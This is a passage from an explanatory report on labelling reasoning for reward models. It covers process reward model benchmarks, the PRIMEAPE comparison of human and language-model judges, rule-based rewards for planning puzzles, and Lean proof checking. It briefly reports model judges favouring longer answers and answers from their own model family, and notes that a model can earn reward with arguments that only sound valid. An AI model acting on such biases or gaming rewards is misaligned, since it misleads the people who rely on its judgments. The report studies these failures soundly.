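The scores are still low on hard problems. A PRM that accepted 80% of sound solutions and found the first mistake in 26.5% of flawed ones would score 39.8.

PRMs look better when tests are based on final answers. The same study used several PRMs to choose the best of eight solutions from one mathematics model on three sets of problems.

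| Source of the PRM's step labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human labels from PRM800K (Qwen team's PRM) | 60.4% |
| Human labels from PRM800K (the study's own PRM) | 60.0% |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 60.4% |
| Continuations, double-checked by a model (Qwen team's PRM) | 60.6% |
| No human labels or answer key | 60.1% |
| Choosing a right answer whenever there is one | 69.1% |

The differences between PRMs are smaller than the typical variation between runs, so a developer who wants right answers could reasonably conclude that human labels aren't worth their price. But the test counts a solution as a success even if its trace contains an error. On *ProcessBench*, which tests how well models find mistakes, the PRM trained on human labels beat open PRMs trained mostly on automatic labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also acknowledges that its method may lag behind the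 best supervised PRMs at locating errors.

### Model judges

A developer can also ask a language model for an explicit verdict based on criteria that people write. According to Pisano and Navigli, VersaPRM used this method to label reasoning steps in physics, law and economics. The labels can only be as good as the model's judgments, so developers need to test those judgments against people's.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human and model judgments of whole answers in seven languages. Trained raters compared 2,205 pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each verdict. They could declare a tie, and took about 12 minutes per pair. Twelve language models then judged the same pairs.

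The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0%, partly because people called a tie in most comparisons of truthfulness and nearly all comparisons of safety. Gemini was much better at recognising the less common verdicts, and its average F1 across the possible verdicts was 0.49, compared with 0.28 for always giving the most common one. Majority votes among several judges were no better than the best single judge. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

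Ten of the twelve model judges favoured the longer answer more often than people did. Some of the longer answers may have deserved to win, but the human raters judged the same pairs and should have favoured those answers too. Since people already overrate length, replacing them with these judges would probably make the bias worse. The judges also favoured answers from their own family of models in nine of the twelve combinations the researchers could test.

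Asking a judge to explain its verdict didn't reliably make it agree with people more. Judges could also write explanations that fully fitted their verdicts when people had reached different ones, so a supporting explanation is weak evidence that a verdict is right. The human verdicts could also be wrong, so a judge that disagreed with them could sometimes have been correct.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Mikhailov and colleagues describe MetaJudge, a 2026 project that compares judges' explanations with the specific points in people's explanations. It found that judges' accuracy on verdicts can hide differences in how well their reasons match human ones. If a proof has a real gap but a judge rejects it for an imaginary flaw, and training rewards the writer for fixing that flaw, the gap will remain.

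### Reasoning that software can check

In some subjects, software can check a step directly, without estimating how convincing or useful it is. Pisano and Navigli use planning problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, where every legal move and its result follow from fixed rules. At each point in a solution, their program tries several random moves, scores them, then makes the best move and continues. They chose the rewards themselves:

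| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Will have to be undone | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not on a shortest route | 0.75 |
| On a shortest route | 1 |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a legal push that leaves a box stuck in a corner might score 0.25. The program labelled about a million steps from nearly 15,000 problems. Adding them to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd made PRMs better at judging reasoning, especially outside mathematics. The labels contain no rater error, but someone still had to decide to score a wasteful move 0.75 and a fatal one 0.25. The method also works only for problems whose rules are completely specified.

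Mathematics has such rules when a proof is written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used formal language, the author states a theorem as code and writes a proof that the software checks inference by inference. Confidence, length and a conclusion that looks right don't affect the result. The garbled mask step would fail because no rule allows a day to contain two days. A model trained on this check can't earn reward with an argument that only sounds valid.

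People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. For instance, Lean's standard library defines 1/0 as 0, which is convenient because division then always gives a number. In ordinary mathematics, no number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but in Lean the claim that one exists can be proved by taking x = 0. Lean would be right to accept the proof, and the mistake would be omitting the condition that x isn't zero. Contradictory assumptions in a theorem are also a problem, because anything can be proved from them. Checking a statement usually takes much less reading than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who knows both the mathematics and the conventions of the formal language.

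Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, and the proof checker accepts formal versions of 400 of them. If experts needed two and a half hours per proof, as they did for each *Hard2Verify* solution, reading all 1,000 would take 2,500 hours. The formal versions could save up to 1,000 of those hours.

A proof checker would reject an inference that drops a minus sign. But it would accept a valid proof of a statement that has the wrong sign, so even the 400 formalised proofs need a reader to check their main claims.

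The code also guarantees only the formal proof. The prose version of the same argument could still skip a case or explain a step wrongly, so a developer who wants models to write good explanations would have to judge the prose separately. The check doesn't reward a clear proof over a convoluted one either.

Few arguments outside mathematics have premises that everyone accepts. A person could formalise the case for free buses by writing "last year's surplus exceeds the fares" and "if so, the city can afford to lose the fares" as assumptions. The software would then confirm that the city can afford to lose the fares. Rater B's objection that one year's surplus can't pay for a recurring cost applies to the second assumption, which the software accepts without checking.
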